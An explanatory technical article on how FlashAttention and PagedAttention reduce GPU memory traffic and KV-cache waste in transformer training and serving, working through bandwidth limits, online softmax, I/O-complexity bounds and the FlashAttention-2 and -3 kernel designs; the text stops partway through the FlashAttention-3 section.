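# FlashAttention and PagedAttention: how efficient attention and serving software changes what language models can do and who can afford them

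## Why moving data, more than arithmetic, limits language models

FlashAttention and PagedAttention make better use of memory when running transformers, the neural networks behind almost all large language models. Most developers train and run these models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to compute attention, the transformer's central operation, without writing its largest intermediate result to the GPU's slow main memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed how to keep the working memory of users' requests in small blocks, so that one GPU can serve more people at once. Neither technique reduces the arithmetic that a model requires, and FlashAttention slightly increases it during training. Even so, FlashAttention trained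 GPT-2, a small language model, up to three times faster than the usual software of its day, and PagedAttention got two to four times as much output from the same hardware.

A modern GPU can multiply numbers far faster than its main memory can supply them, so in much of a language model's work, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

### What attention computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, in which each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. Both parts mostly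 multiply the vectors by weights, which are numbers learned in training.

To compute attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the second token should count for the first. In a model that generates text, a token receives scores only for itself and the tokens before it. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

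For a text of N tokens, the queries, keys and values form three matrices Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns, and the whole operation takes three lines:

S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

The factor √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d is large, this spread makes the gradients of softmax, the signals from which a model learns, almost vanish. Dividing by √d restores the variance to 1. Each layer runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, with different weights.

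Q, K, V and O grow in proportion to the length of the text. The attention matrices S and P each have a row and a column for every token, so they grow with the square of the length. At 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel, S has 4.3 billion entries. Stored as 16-bit numbers, at two bytes per entry, S takes 8.6 GB for one head in one layer. Q for the same head, with d = 128, takes 17 MB.

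### Fast arithmetic and slow memory

Both teams took their measurements on NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. Its main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds 40 or 80 GB depending on the version and transfers 1.5 to 2.0 TB/s. The chip contains 108 small processors, each with 192 KB of on-chip memory (SRAM) next to its arithmetic units. Dao and colleagues put the total bandwidth of this on-chip memory at about 19 TB/s, roughly ten times that of HBM. But it holds only about 20 MB in total. NVIDIA (2020) also lists a 40 MB cache shared by all the processors, still far too small for an 8.6 GB matrix.

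A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one operation. It reads its inputs from HBM, computes on the chip and writes its results back to HBM, where the next kernel has to fetch them again. Whether that traffic limits speed depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it does per byte moved. According to NVIDIA, the A100 can do up to 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Its memory delivers 2.0 TB/s, so the GPU can do 156 operations for each byte delivered. A kernel with a lower intensity than that is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units wait for data and faster ones would not help. A kernel with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

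*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, works through the two most relevant cases. The dot product of two long vectors needs one multiplication and one addition for every four bytes read, an intensity of half an operation per byte, so almost any chip has to wait for data. When a chip multiplies a group of B vectors by a large weight matrix, it reads each two-byte weight once and uses it for B multiplications and B additions, so the intensity is about B. Large matrix multiplications are therefore compute-bound if enough vectors share the weights.

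The table gives figures for four NVIDIA GPUs, collected in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The last column is the arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth.

| GPU | HBM | Bandwidth | Peak 16-bit arithmetic | FLOP per byte needed to be compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 156 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 990 trillion FLOP/s | about 296 |
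| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 990 trillion FLOP/s | about 206 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | about 281 |

The imbalance has grown over the long run. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to two decades of server hardware and found that peak arithmetic tripled every two years while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare NVIDIA GPUs from 2012 to 2022 and find that 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening. That trend is less clear in the table, where the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic to bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100 but has not risen since, partly because NVIDIA gave the H200 faster memory without changing its arithmetic. Even if the ratio stays near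 300, a kernel whose intensity is 1 is still limited by bandwidth. Ma and Patterson also report that HBM became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025.

Data movement limits standard attention more than arithmetic does. Standard attention runs as three kernels. The first reads Q and K and writes S, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P and V and writes O. An N × N matrix therefore crosses between HBM and the chip four times, for a total of 8N² bytes. The two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations, so the intensity is about d/2 operations per byte, or 64 for a head with d = 128, regardless of the text's length. The A100 needs 156 to keep its arithmetic units busy. For the 65,536-token example, one head moves 34 GB, which takes 17 milliseconds at 2.0 TB/s, while the arithmetic takes 7 milliseconds. Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights,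 has 40 layers of 40 heads. A model of that shape would do this 1,600 times to process one such text, and would spend about 27 seconds on this traffic alone.

Measurements on real models support the same conclusion at much shorter sequence lengths. Dao and colleagues ran the forward pass of standard attention for GPT-2, and the backward pass that computes gradients, on an A100 with 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The GPU moved 40.3 GB to and from HBM in 41.7 milliseconds. At the A100's rated bandwidth, moving that much data takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, about half to two-thirds of the total time.

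Two years earlier, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, had timed every operation in a layer of BERT, an early transformer, during training on NVIDIA's V100. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic and took 61% of the time. Softmax and similar normalising steps made up 0.17% of the arithmetic and took 25.5% of the time, and simple element-by-element operations took the remaining 13.5%. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that training had become memory-bound, which is somewhat stronger than their figures support, since matrix multiplication still took most of the time. But the other 39% of the time went on 0.2% of the arithmetic, and better handling of data could reduce that share.

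### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the GPU can process all the tokens of many sequences together and use each weight it fetches from HBM for thousands of tokens. Answering a user's request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel, much as in training. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

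Decode leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused because the GPU must read every weight in the model to produce one token. (Models that activate only some of their parts for each token need to read only the weights in those parts.) A model with 13 billion weights fills 26 GB, and the 40 GB version of the A100, which reads memory at 1.555 TB/s, takes 17 milliseconds to read them. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, 26 billion operations in all. The chip can do these in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

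Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two models of nearly the same size and total arithmetic. BERT-Base processes its input all at once, while GPT-2 generates token by token. On the same Intel processor, with one sequence at a time, GPT-2 took much longer at every length they tried. On GPUs, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that the feed-forward network performs about 95 FLOP per byte in prefill and about 8 in decode. For the Qwen3 models, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

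Prefill is not always compute-bound. With very short prompts, each weight read from memory is used for too few tokens, and *FengHuang* notes that models which activate only some of their parts also push prefill towards the memory limit. Meanwhile, usage has shifted towards decode, the phase more limited by data movement. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that they spend a larger fraction of their time in decode.

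The usual remedy is batching, in which the GPU decodes many requests together and reads the weights once to produce one new token for each. By the rule for matrix multiplication, the intensity is about equal to the number of requests, so the work on the weights stays memory-bound until the batch reaches roughly 200 requests on the 40 GB A100, or 300 on an H100. Until then, each added request adds little time to this part of a step. Doubling the batch therefore nearly halves the hardware time per token, which accounts for most of the savings from serving many users at once.

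### The KV cache

Memory capacity usually stops the batch from growing that far. To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These never change, because no token draws on later ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in HBM, in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the model would process the whole text again at every step. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* shows that for an answer of n tokens, the cache reduces the feed-forward work from the order of n² to n, and the attention work from n³ to n².

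Its size follows directly from the shape of the model. Every layer stores one key and one value for each token. Across all the heads of a layer, the keys together have as many numbers as the token's own vector (the hidden size), and so do the values. Hence:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × hidden size × bytes per number

Kwon and colleagues calculate the size of the key-value cache for the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, a Meta model with 40 layers and a hidden size of 5,120. In 16-bit numbers, each token takes 2 (key and value) × 40 (layers) × 5,120 (hidden size) × 2 (bytes), or about 800 KB. A request at OPT's maximum length of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 1.6 GB. On a 40 GB A100, the weights occupy about 65% of the memory and leave close to 30%, or about 12 GB, for the cache. That is enough for seven full-length requests, but it would take 200 to keep the arithmetic units busy.

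The cache grows quickly with longer contexts and larger models. Pope, Douglas and colleagues calculated in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) that a model with more than 500 billion parameters, serving 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each, would need a 3 TB cache, three times the size of its weights. Applying the formula to GPT-3, Patel and Singh get 618 GB for one request of 128,000 tokens, though GPT-3 could not accept a request nearly that long. Many newer models shrink the cache by having several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3 70B, which does this, would need 43 GB for a request of the same length, by Patel and Singh's calculation.

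The cache also costs time. Batching cannot spread the reading of it, because each request has its own, and each two-byte number that the GPU reads from it serves one multiplication and one addition. Attention in decode therefore has an intensity of about 1 at any batch size, as long as each head keeps its own keys and values. The shortest possible time for one decode step, while the work on the weights is still memory-bound, is

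(size of weights + requests in the batch × cache per request) / memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model applies this to Llama 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. One request at a time gives at most 200 tokens per second, and a batch of 16 gives 788. A batch of 240 would give only 964, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches. It would also need over 1.6 TB of memory, and the eight chips have 128 GB.

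Before 2023, serving software left much of its KV cache memory unused. Because the length of an answer was not known in advance, the software reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. A request that ended after 200 tokens could hold space for 2,048 until it finished. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues profiled, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory reserved for the KV cache held the keys and values of actual tokens.

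There are therefore two problems, which need separate solutions. In training and prefill, the GPU writes and rereads an attention matrix that grows with the square of the text's length, although the layer passes on only the much smaller O. In decode, each new token produces a single row of scores, so that matrix hardly matters. The batch size there depends on how many caches fit in memory, and most of the space reserved for them went unused.

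## Computing exact attention without storing the attention matrix

Standard attention writes the matrices S and P to HBM because of softmax. Each weight in a row of P is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in that row, so a kernel that holds only part of a row cannot yet compute any of that row's weights. Since S does not fit on the chip, standard attention writes it to HBM piece by piece and reads it back once it is complete.

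FlashAttention computes the softmax in blocks instead. It starts averaging the values before it has the whole row of scores, and corrects the partial average as it computes more scores. S and P never leave the chip, and the output matches the standard formula apart from small rounding differences.

### Softmax one block at a time

Taking the exponential of a score of about 89 or more overflows the number formats most common in training. Software therefore finds the largest score in the row, m, and subtracts it from every score before taking exponentials. This divides the numerator and denominator of each weight by eᵐ, so the weight doesn't change. Finding the maximum takes an extra pass over the row, before the pass that adds up the exponentials and the pass that computes the weights.

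Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, found the maximum and the sum in a single pass. Their method, online softmax, goes along the row with a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ. For each new score x it computes

m_new = max(m, x)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + e^(x − m_new)

If x is no larger than m, the factor in front of ℓ is 1 and the old sum does not change. If x is larger, the factor shrinks the old sum to what it would have been had x been the maximum from the start. The same rule merges the results for separate stretches of a row, in any order, so a GPU can work on many stretches in parallel.

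On NVIDIA's V100, online softmax ran up to 1.3 times as fast as the usual method, because it accessed memory three times per score instead of four. Milakov and Gimelshein wrote it for the last layer of a language model, which turns scores for every word in the vocabulary into probabilities. They noted that it was still memory-bound, and that merging it with the operation before it would avoid writing the scores to memory and reading them back.

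In attention, softmax can also merge with the operation after it, since the weights serve only to average the values. The partial average O then needs the same correction as the sum. For a new block of scores s with values v, let m̃ be the largest score in the block and ℓ̃ the sum of e^(s − m̃) over the block. The update is

m_new = max(m, m̃)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + e^(m̃ − m_new) ℓ̃

O_new = [e^(m − m_new) ℓ O + e^(m̃ − m_new) Σ e^(s − m̃) v] / ℓ_new

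Multiplying O by ℓ undoes the previous division, so that old and new contributions can be added on the same scale.

Take one query and four keys, with single numbers as values to keep it short. The first block has scores 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20. Its maximum is 3, so

ℓ = e^(−2) + e^0 = 1.135

O = (0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 1.135 = 18.81

The next block has scores 2 and 5 and values 30 and 40. Its own maximum is 5, its sum is e^(−3) + e^0 = 1.050, and its weighted values add up to 0.050 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 41.49. The overall maximum rises from 3 to 5, which shrinks the old results by e^(3 − 5) = 0.135:

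ℓ_new = 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203

O_new = (0.135 × 1.135 × 18.81 + 41.49) / 1.203 = 36.88

Computing all four weights at once gives 0.015, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.831, and the weighted average of 10, 20, 30 and 40 is again 36.88.

### FlashAttention step by step

Dao and colleagues apply this update to blocks of a matrix. They divide K and V into blocks of B_c rows, and Q and O into blocks of B_r rows. For each row of O, HBM also holds the current m and ℓ. One kernel then does everything:

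1. Load a block of K and the matching block of V into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of Q, with its partial output and its m and ℓ.
3. Multiply the block of Q by the transposed block of K on the chip, which gives a B_r × B_c block of scores, and find each row's maximum and sum.
4. Update m, ℓ and the partial output with the formulas above, and write them back to HBM.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the next block of Q. After the last one, return to step 1 for the next block of K and V.

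After each round of the outer loop, O holds the exact attention output for the keys processed so far, so after the last round it holds the output for all the keys.

Dao and colleagues choose block sizes so that the blocks fit in on-chip memory together. If that memory holds M numbers, they set B_c to M/4d and B_r to the smaller of M/4d and d. The blocks of K and V then take a quarter of the memory each, and the block of scores takes at most another quarter. On an A100, 192 KB would hold 98,304 two-byte numbers. If a kernel could use all of it, a head with d = 64 would get blocks of 384 keys and 64 queries.

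The same recurrence is still in use. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, states it for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs but simplifies it by leaving the output undivided until the last block. In the example, that means carrying 21.35 and then 44.38, and dividing by 1.203 once at the end. Hu also notes a drawback of the method, which is that the chip has to finish the softmax on a block of scores before it can multiply that block by V.

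### Recomputing the matrix for the backward pass

Training also needs gradients for Q, K and V. The gradient for the output, written dO, arrives from the next layer. The chain rule then gives

dV = Pᵀ dO

dP = dO Vᵀ

dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ (dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dPᵢⱼ

dQ = dS K / √d

dK = dSᵀ Q / √d

Standard software keeps P in HBM after the forward pass because the formulas for dV and dS use it. During the backward pass, the software also writes dP and dS to HBM, each of which is as large as P.

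FlashAttention keeps only O and the final m and ℓ of each row. For a text of 65,536 tokens, m and ℓ add 131,072 numbers per head to the output, whereas P has 4.3 billion. In the backward pass, the kernel loads blocks of Q and K, multiplies them again and computes the block of P as e^(S − m) / ℓ. It needs no running correction because m and ℓ are already final. The sum Dᵢ simplifies to the dot product of row i of dO with row i of O, two vectors of length d, so computing it doesn't require a complete row of P. Many models also set random entries of P to zero during training, a technique called dropout. FlashAttention saves the state of the random-number generator and regenerates the same pattern in the backward pass, which avoids storing another N × N table.

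Recomputing an entry of S takes 2d operations, or 128 for d = 64. Reading the corresponding entry of P from HBM moves two bytes, and an A100 can do 312 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver them. The blocks of Q and K have to be on the chip anyway to compute dK and dQ. If nothing will read P later, the forward pass doesn't need to write it.

That calculation uses peak arithmetic rates and leaves out the exponentials, so the real margin is thinner. Dao and colleagues report a comparison that isolates the effect of recomputation fairly well. They started from the code of NVIDIA's fused attention kernel, which handled texts of up to 512 tokens and stored P for the backward pass. At 512 tokens, FlashAttention's forward pass was faster than NVIDIA's (0.81 milliseconds against 1.14) because it didn't write P, but its backward pass was slower (2.00 against 1.81). In total, FlashAttention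 was 5% faster at 512 tokens, 8% faster at 256 and 4% slower at 128. On short texts, then, recomputing P took about as long overall as storing it in a well-made kernel. Recomputation saved much more time against standard attention, which moves several N × N matrices in each direction.

### What earlier work had done and what was new

Six months before FlashAttention, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) showed how to compute exact attention without storing the matrix. Its method also processed keys and values in chunks, used a running maximum to keep the exponentials in range, and recomputed intermediate results for the backward pass. On one Google TPU v3 chip, at 16,384 tokens, it cut the extra memory from 1 GB to 17 MB for the forward pass alone, and from 2 GB to 64 MB with gradients. Processing a million tokens took 45 seconds for one attention head.

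Rabe and Staats's method saved memory but ran 8 to 13% slower than standard attention at sequence lengths of 4,096 and 16,384, and 30 to 35% slower when computing gradients. In a later revision, they suggest that this is partly because standard attention on TPUs already balances arithmetic and memory bandwidth. They also acknowledge that in 2019 Jang and colleagues had published the trick of postponing softmax's division, though without drawing the conclusion about memory.

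Tiling, online softmax and recomputation were all known in 2022, and Dao and colleagues call them well established. They changed the goal from minimising attention's peak memory use, as Rabe and Staats had done, to minimising the number of bytes moved between HBM and the chip. Unlike the earlier goal, this required keeping each chunk on the chip between operations. PyTorch and similar tools did not give that control over memory, so they wrote a single kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming language.

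FlashAttention also differs from Rabe and Staats's algorithm in two ways. It updates one output in place, while theirs keeps a temporary output for every chunk and combines them at the end. For the backward pass, FlashAttention uses the gradient formulas above and recomputes only the attention matrix, while Rabe and Staats use a general technique that reruns the forward computation, including the temporary outputs.

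### How much data has to move

Dao and colleagues prove that standard attention moves Θ(Nd + N²) numbers to and from HBM, while FlashAttention moves Θ(N²d²/M). Here N is the number of tokens, d is the length of each vector, and M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory, with M between d and Nd. Θ means "grows in proportion to".

The proof for standard attention adds up the reads and writes of its three kernels, each of which reads or writes at least one N × N matrix. For FlashAttention, a block of K or V that fills a fixed share of on-chip memory has about M/d rows, so there are about Nd/M blocks. The kernel loads each block once and passes over all of Q and O for it, moving about Nd numbers per pass. The total is therefore about N²d²/M. The same count holds for the backward pass.

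For a fixed chip, this traffic is still proportional to N², but FlashAttention divides it by roughly M/d². The memory it occupies becomes linear in N. The reduction in traffic depends strongly on d. The forward pass loops over Q and O 4Nd/M times, and each loop reads Q and O and writes O, moving 3Nd numbers, for a total of 12N²d²/M. With M = 98,304 and d = 64, the total is about half of N², an eightfold saving over the 4N² of standard attention. With d = 128, it is 2N², a twofold saving.

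Dao and colleagues generally found FlashAttention two to four times as fast as standard attention on an A100 GPU with a head dimension of 64. The speedup was smaller with a head dimension of 128. It was also smaller on the T4, which has less on-chip memory, and slightly larger on the RTX 3090, whose main memory is slower.

Another test varied the number of keys per block. The forward pass became faster as blocks grew to about 256 keys, then stopped improving. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, explains why. With blocks of B_c keys, the forward pass does 4N²d operations and moves about 6N²d/B_c bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is about 2B_c/3. At 256 keys that is 171 operations per byte, just above the 156 at which an A100 becomes compute-bound.

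### Whether less traffic is possible

Dao and colleagues also prove a limited lower bound. No exact algorithm can beat N²d²/M, in order of growth, for every M between d and Nd. To prove this, they consider only the largest M. When the chip can hold about Nd numbers, N²d²/M is also about Nd, and any algorithm has to move that many just to read its inputs and write its output. This leaves open whether a better algorithm exists for a realistic M. For 65,536 tokens and d = 64, Nd is 4.2 million, over forty times what one of the A100's processors can hold.

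Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, settled the question for all M. The least possible traffic with ordinary matrix multiplication is

Θ(min(N²d²/M, N²d/√M))

The two expressions are equal when M = d². If M is larger than d², the minimum is N²d²/M, and FlashAttention is optimal up to a constant factor. If M is smaller, the minimum is N²d/√M, and Saha and Ye give an algorithm that achieves it by working in square tiles and writing out the attention matrix. Storing the matrix does not raise the order of growth there, because any method must move at least N² numbers. GPUs are in the large-M range: d² is 4,096 for d = 64 and 16,384 for d = 128, and each processor on an A100 can hold 98,304 numbers.

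The argument for large M divides the computation into phases that each move M numbers. During one phase the chip has access to at most 2M numbers, including those it held at the start. A score needs a full row of Q and a full row of K, each with d numbers, so the chip can work with at most about M/d rows of each and complete about (M/d)² scores. All N² scores therefore take about N²d²/M² phases, which move about N²d²/M numbers in total. Saha and Ye make this rigorous with the red-blue pebble game, a model from 1981 in which red pebbles mark values on the chip, blue pebbles mark values in slow memory, and each transfer between the two counts as one move.

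Saha and Ye also show that, for large M, algorithms that multiply matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary method do not need less traffic. They treat the data held on the chip as a message from which someone has to reconstruct a set of scores, and show that a message of that length can determine at most about (M/d)² of them.

The theorem still assumes that the algorithm computes every entry of QKᵀ at some point, whether or not it stores them. It would not apply to an exact method that avoided computing the scores. The bound also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that moves half as much data.

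Later papers have extended the bound. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) proved matching bounds for the gradients in *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes*. The dividing line is again M = d², and FlashAttention is again optimal above it. In *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game*, Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman (2025) used a more permissive model, which lets the chip build up results from partial ones, and found the same minimum for attention. *FlashBoB* (2026) extends the bound to gradients of gradients and specifies that it does not cover algorithms that receive a ready-made attention matrix as input.

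### More arithmetic in less time

Dao and colleagues also timed FlashAttention in their GPT-2 test, which covers the forward and backward passes for 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model, GPT-2 medium, has 16 heads per layer and d = 64.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from HBM | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

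FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finished in less than a fifth of the time, because it moved about a ninth of the data. The extra arithmetic comes from the recomputation. Standard attention needs two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. FlashAttention adds a seventh, which by itself would suggest an increase of about a sixth. Six multiplications for each of 1,024 heads come to about 820 billion operations, so the absolute counts look too low for a batch of this size, and only the ratio between them is informative.

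At the A100's rated bandwidth, moving 4.4 GB takes 2.2 to 2.9 milliseconds, or 30 to 40% of FlashAttention's running time. For standard attention, data movement takes half to two-thirds of the time by the same calculation. The GPU therefore spent most of FlashAttention's running time computing or waiting for something other than HBM, and later versions of the kernel focused on reducing that time.

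FlashAttention's arithmetic still grows with the square of the length of the text. In a separate benchmark, Dao and colleagues timed it at 587 milliseconds for 16,384 tokens and 9,341 milliseconds for 65,536, so four times as many tokens took about 16 times as long.

### Why saving arithmetic had not saved time

For several years before 2022, researchers tried to avoid the quadratic growth in computation by approximating attention. Linformer compresses the keys and values of the whole text into a fixed number of rows. Reformer uses hashing to find the keys most similar to each query and ignores the rest. Longformer and BigBird compute scores mainly between neighbouring tokens. The arithmetic in all of these methods grows linearly or almost linearly with the length of the text, but many were no faster in practice and few people adopted them.

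Dao and colleagues attribute this to memory traffic, which designers of approximate methods tended to ignore. These methods also add steps such as hashing, sorting and gathering rows, and each step that runs as a separate kernel adds a round trip to HBM.

The table gives their timings in milliseconds for the forward and backward passes, with 16 sequences and 8 heads on a 40 GB A100. A dash means the method ran out of memory or did not support that sequence length.

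| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention (PyTorch) | 2.35 | 8.29 | 31.75 | 124.19 | – | – |
| FlashAttention | 0.95 | 2.55 | 9.56 | 37.49 | 147.75 | 586.61 |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 4.19 | 8.04 | 15.71 | 30.92 |
| Longformer | 2.51 | 3.10 | 10.39 | 22.49 | 60.44 | – |
| Local attention | 2.06 | 6.06 | 20.94 | 42.01 | 84.08 | 168.48 |
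| Reformer | 14.60 | 28.74 | 57.79 | 116.34 | 237.57 | – |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.95 | 4.12 | 7.64 | 16.60 |

Reformer took more than three times as long as ordinary exact attention at 1,024 tokens and matched its speed only at about 4,000. The approximate methods compared even less well with FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues write that these methods start to run faster than FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens, but in their own figures only Linformer does so that early. Longformer becomes faster between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and local attention between 4,096 and 8,192, while Reformer ran out of memory before it caught up. The comparison slightly disadvantages local attention, whose code worked only with 32-bit numbers, and slightly favors Longformer, which ran without the masking that the others had to apply.

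On Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, Linformer ran 2.5 times as fast as a standard transformer but was less accurate, averaging 54.9% against 59.3%. FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast and scored 59.8%. Dao and colleagues note that results on this benchmark depend heavily on tuning. The half-point difference between FlashAttention and the standard transformer is meaningless, since both compute exact attention, but Linformer's gap of more than four points is harder to dismiss.

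FlashAttention removed most of the reason to approximate attention for texts of up to one or two thousand tokens, which covered most language models in 2022. There was still good reason to approximate for long texts. At 16,384 tokens, the approximate method Linformer was 19 times as fast as FlashAttention, and the gap widens each time the text length doubles.

### Block-sparse FlashAttention

The last row of the table is an approximate method that Dao and colleagues built on the same kernel. The user chooses in advance which blocks of the attention matrix to compute, and the kernel skips the others without loading their data. If s is the share of blocks it keeps, the traffic falls to

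Θ(Nd + N²d²s/M)

The Nd term remains because the kernel has to write the output no matter how few blocks it computes. A common choice is to let s shrink as 1/√N, which makes the traffic grow as N√N instead of N².

Doing less arithmetic does save time here, because the kernel skips whole blocks and processes the rest as before, with no extra steps that go through HBM. Dao and colleagues found that the running time fell in proportion to the number of blocks skipped. At 65,536 tokens, the block-sparse version took 64 milliseconds, compared with 9,341 for the exact version. It was also faster than every approximate method they tested at almost every length.

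Unlike FlashAttention, block-sparse FlashAttention changes what the model computes. Dao and colleagues used a fixed "butterfly" pattern that ignores the text, so a token cannot attend directly to anything in a skipped block, however relevant. On Long Range Arena, this made no visible difference to accuracy, which averaged 59.6%, and gave a 2.8-fold speedup. But those tests used small models on short tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well a large language model would work with a pattern fixed in advance.

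## Rewriting the attention kernel for each GPU generation

All four versions of FlashAttention compute attention in blocks with online softmax and recompute the attention matrix in the backward pass. They differ in how they divide that work among the parts of a GPU. Each new generation of NVIDIA's chips speeds up some of those parts much more than others, so a kernel that keeps one chip busy can leave much of the next one idle.

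The original FlashAttention left much of even the A100's computing capacity unused. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original's forward pass reached 30 to 50% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, a share known as utilisation, and its backward pass 25 to 35%. Well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%.

### FlashAttention-2: dividing the work on the A100

A GPU runs a kernel as many thread blocks, each on one of the chip's processors. The threads in a block work in groups of 32 called warps. FlashAttention used one thread block for each attention head of each sequence. When a model with 16 heads processed a single long text, it therefore occupied 16 of the A100's 108 processors and left the other 92 idle.

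FlashAttention-2 swaps the two loops, making the outer loop run over blocks of queries and the inner loop over blocks of keys and values. The blocks of queries are independent, so different processors can work on different blocks. With 128 queries per block, a text of 16,384 tokens gives 128 thread blocks per head, enough to fill the chip. The partial output also stays on the chip until it is complete, whereas FlashAttention wrote it to HBM and read it back for every block of keys. Dao credits the loop order and the split along the sequence to Phil Tillet, who had used both in a version in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU kernels.

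Dao also changed how the warps divide the work within a block. In FlashAttention, each of four warps took a quarter of the keys and computed a partial sum for every query. The warps then had to write these sums to on-chip memory and add them up. In FlashAttention-2, each warp takes a quarter of the queries and computes their results without having to combine sums with the other warps.

Arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications also took more time than its small share of the operations suggests. The A100 multiplies matrices in special units called tensor cores, at 312 trillion operations per second. Its other units perform 19.5 trillion, so each operation there takes 16 times as long. FlashAttention-2 therefore divides the output by the running sum once, at the end, instead of after every block. In models that generate text, it also skips every block of scores in which all the keys come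 after all the queries. About half the blocks in a long text are of this kind, and skipping them makes the kernel 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

On an A100, FlashAttention-2 ran 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as FlashAttention and reached up to 230 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), or 73% utilisation. Dao also trained a GPT-style model with 2.7 billion weights on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Each GPU achieved 80 TFLOP/s without FlashAttention, 175 with it and 225 with FlashAttention-2. These training figures by convention count the whole attention matrix, although the kernel skips nearly half of it. For a model with the shape of GPT-3's 2.7-billion version, counting only the part it computes would lower 225 TFLOP/s to about 190, and utilisation from 72% to about 60%. The three training speeds can still be compared because they all use the same convention.

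### FlashAttention-3: overlapping the steps on the H100

The H100's peak rate is about three times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2, run unchanged on the H100, reached at most 335 TFLOP/s. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports 35% utilisation for FlashAttention-2 on the H100, compared with 80 to 90% for matrix multiplication.

Part of the reason was that FlashAttention-2 did not use the H100's new instructions. It also waited for each step to finish before starting the next. On the H100, a thread can start a copy from HBM or a matrix multiplication and go on to other work while dedicated hardware completes it. FlashAttention-3 uses this by giving the warps different jobs. Producer warps load blocks of K and V into a ring of buffers, and consumer warps do the computation. Producers need few registers, the private storage of each thread, so the kernel reassigns most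 of theirs to the consumers.

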